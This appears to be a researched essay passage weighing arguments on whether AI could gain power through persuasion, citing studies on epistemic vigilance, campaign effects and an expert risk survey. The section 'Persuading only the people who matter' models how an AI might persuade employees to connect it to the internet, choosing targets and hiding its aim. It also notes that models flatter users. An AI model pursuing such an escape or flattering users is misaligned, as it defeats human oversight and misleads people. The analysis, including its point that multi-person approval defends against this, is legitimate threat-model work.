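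In November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement with long, open-ended tasks. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They want resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected failures, to become central to defence, with alignment as only one part of it.

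Narayanan also told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that it is valid to worry about and research threats to humanity. He and his colleagues now give self-improvement much more attention than they did in 2025, but they still forecast that the effects will take decades.

### Are people hard to fool?

Much research in psychology supports doubts about superhuman persuasion. In 2010 Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues described "epistemic vigilance", the habits people use to check claims and sources before believing them. Mercier expanded the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that if listening to others had usually harmed people, they would have evolved to stop listening, and nobody would have gained anything by speaking. He concludes that people must be fairly good at telling useful messages from harmful ones.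 They compare a claim with what they already know, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the reasons offered.

Mercier concludes that mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against what people already think. Nazi radio propaganda, for example, increased antisemitism where it was already common, but backfired in places with little history of it. People also hold many false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. One believer went there with a rifle to free the children, but others only left one-star reviews.

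However, this vigilance evolved for dealing with other people. A neighbour who often lied would get a bad reputation, and a trader's interests were usually obvious. A chatbot may give someone good advice on a hundred recipes and tax forms before its owner changes its instructions overnight. The user had good reason to trust it until then, and may not be able to tell from its manner that anything has changed.

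Vigilant people should also be able to tell good reasons from bad ones, but participants in the experiments on expert persuaders hardly noticed when their partner made things up. Most of the change in their opinions faded, however, as Mercier's theory would predict if they kept comparing the new opinion with everything else they heard.

### Why campaigns change so few votes

In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that leaflets, calls, visits and advertisements had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments with political advertisements. On average, an advertisement changed vote choice by less than one percentage point, and the effects were small whatever the message and whoever saw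 it.

Campaigns employ clever people, spend billions of dollars and badly want to win. If they still achieve so little, a more intelligent campaign might not achieve much either. But voters in a general election usually know which party they prefer and have already heard from both sides. These experiments measure the effect of one more leaflet, so they are a poor guide to what happens when somebody asks a trusted assistant about a subject they know nothing about.

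In another experiment, closer to that situation, Broockman and Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival CNN instead in September 2020. After a month, the viewers had learned about stories that Fox covered less, and some of their political attitudes had changed. Most of these changes faded after the payments stopped and people returned to their usual channel. A steady source of information seems able to influence people who would ignore an advertisement, at least while they keep using that source. An AI assistant that people consult by choice could keep that influence for years.

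Small effects can also matter in a close race. Florida decided the 2000 American presidential election by an official margin of 537 votes. But winning one election is still far from controlling people, because voters can remove the winner at the next one.

### A 2023 argument that has partly held up

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They thought any increase in the amount of misinformation would matter little, because there was already far more than anyone could read and a small group of people who sought it out consumed most of it. AI might also make fakes more convincing, but propagandists could already make convincing fakes and often found crude ones good enough. They expected personalised messages to be little more persuasive than others, and such messages would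 still have to reach the right person.

Later evidence supports them on personalisation, which added very little to AI's persuasive effect in the large British study. Their view also fits the findings of Narayanan and Kapoor, who in 2024 examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is "not an AI problem", according to their list of essays, *At a glance*.

The 2023 argument looks weaker for conversations with chatbots. It mainly concerned posts, pictures and videos, which compete for attention with everything else online. People who consult a chatbot are already paying attention to it, and newer models have persuaded people more effectively than campaign videos. The article is still a good answer to the fear of a flood of fake news, but it doesn't settle how much influence an assistant could have over its regular users.

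### Can anyone steer what they can't predict?

Narayanan and Kapoor think human affairs contain a good deal of irreducible error, uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove. In 2025 they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

Individual lives are also hard to predict. In a scientific competition, 160 teams used thousands of facts about children and their families to predict outcomes when the children were 15, including their school grades and whether the family had been evicted. In the results, published in 2020, the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four facts.

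Chance also affects what groups do, because people copy each other. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in 2006 with a website where people could listen to and download unknown songs. They divided visitors into groups, and in eight of the groups people could see what others in their group had downloaded. Different songs became hits in different groups, although all the groups had the same songs. An AI that planned to change a country's culture would face the same kind of luck on a much larger scale.

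Influencing people doesn't always require predicting what they will do. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and responding to it, without forecasting the weather. In the same way, an AI that saw the reactions of millions of users could keep adjusting its messages, even if it could never predict what any of them would believe in a year. This method works for aims that allow many attempts, such as holding people's attention. It helps much less with a coup, where the first mistake may end any chance of success.

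### Rivals and copies

An AI that tried to control people would probably have competitors. Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that many competing systems could check each other, and that concentrated power is more dangerous than wide access to AI. Someone who distrusted one assistant could ask another. If two equally persuasive systems argued for opposite sides, their effects would largely cancel out among people who used both.

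The effects of two AI systems pushing opinion in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out if one system were much more popular. Suppose each can shift its users' opinions by 10 points, but one reaches half the population and the other a twentieth. Averaged over the population, the shifts are 5 points one way and 0.5 points the other, so nine-tenths of the first system's effect remains. Competition also does little to correct faults that customers like. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred flattering answers, which gives rival companies a reason to flatter their users too.

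Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. A related problem is that an intelligence explosion could put one system so far ahead that the others could no longer restrain it.

AI can also hold many conversations at once. A service that held 100,000 at a time, each lasting 14 minutes, would complete 10,000 about every minute and a half, roughly as many as a professional canvasser has in a whole career. It could use the results to improve later conversations. But extra copies of the AI would soon be competing for the same people's time. They are more useful for finding the one person in a large organisation who will agree to a request.

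### Persuading only the people who matter

A person can control a country or a company without controlling everyone in it. Adolf Hitler had no wealth or office when he joined a party of a few dozen members in 1919, and he became its leader largely through his skill as a speaker. The party won 37 per cent of the national vote in July 1932 and a smaller share in November. Hitler became chancellor the following January because a small circle of politicians, who believed they could control him, persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him.

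Hitler's rise shows that someone with few resources can gain enormous power mainly by persuasion. But he also had help from an economic depression, widespread resentment and a private army. Many other gifted speakers of the time never gained power, so his success is poor evidence of how often persuasion alone is enough. An AI would be at a further disadvantage because it could not hold office as he did and would need people to act for it.

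For a system that wants one particular favour, the odds depend on whether it needs any member of a group to agree or all of them. Suppose that any one of 50 employees could connect it to the internet, and that it has an independent 5 per cent chance of persuading each. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

If all ten members of a committee must agree, and the system has a 90 per cent chance of persuading each one, it succeeds only 35 per cent of the time, even though it is far more persuasive than in the first case. Requiring several people to approve a dangerous step can therefore protect against even a very good persuader, as long as it can't use one member to influence the rest.

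The 92 per cent figure also depends on the system being able to fail any number of times. If each employee were as likely to report the attempt as to give in, and the first report stopped the system, its chance of success would fall to about 50 per cent. The system could improve its odds by choosing its targets carefully and hiding its aim, but it would then have to learn a lot about each person without arousing suspicion.

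### Distraction and prophecy

Other critics think superhuman AI gets too much attention. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, calls the risk of extinction "made-up" and blames science fiction for the idea (*Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, another interview with Mounk). If he is right, the time spent on that risk would be better spent on the harm AI does today.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published experiments on whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about catastrophic risks from AI increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that such talk doesn't distract the public, though it doesn't show how legislators divide their time or funders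 their money.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better version of the objection, which would hold even if attention were unlimited. Governments might try to contain a superintelligence by restricting advanced AI to a few organisations under central control. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, this would increase the danger that powerful people use it for their own ends. Not every measure has this drawback, since Narayanan and Kapoor think more transparency would help in either case.

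Some critics think predictions of a singularity serve the people who make them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) compare the AI in such forecasts to an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

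Predicting a singularity or an AI takeover can also help bring it about. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, belief in the singularity has influenced investment and government policy and may be wrong. Axios reports that investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence to build AI that improves itself. Mounk mentions the possibility that AI models learn how they are supposed to behave from stories about AI takeovers in their training data.

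None of this shows that the forecasts are false. Chip makers treated Moore's law as a target, which probably helped keep it true for decades, but doing so couldn't remove the physical limits on transistors. Similarly, investors can fund more AI research but can't control how quickly its returns diminish.

People can also call AI ordinary out of self-interest, for example to avoid regulation. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), the education writer Audrey Watters rejects the word "normal" and points out that it, too, is a rhetorical choice. The charge of prophecy is most convincing against the word "inevitable", because people who believe nothing can change the outcome have no reason to try.

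### What 272 experts feared

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

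Loss of human agency and autonomy was one of the 24 risks, but it wasn't among the five that the experts rated most severe or the five they most often named as a top concern. The table compares it with related risks, assuming that governments and companies do nothing new about AI. The severity scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts who put it in their top three |
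|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, including persuasion | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Outside the top five |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside the top five | Above 5% | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Outside the top five | Above 5% | 21.6% |
| Loss of human agency | Outside the top five | Above 5% | Outside the top five |

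These probabilities use a broad definition of "catastrophe" that includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A risk could reach the threshold through financial losses alone. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

The experts may also have been more worried than their colleagues. Some nominated themselves, and the experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Participants also saw each other's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since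 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

The ratings for loss of agency might instead be too low. Saeri and colleagues measured severity in ten areas, such as deaths, money, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. None directly covers people who are safe and prosperous but no longer make their own decisions. Five years is also a short time for gradual disempowerment, which might take decades. The low ranking is therefore poor evidence that human agency is safe. The survey mainly shows that in late 2025 these experts worried more about what people would do with AI and the power it would give them than about people slowly ceasing to decide for themselves.
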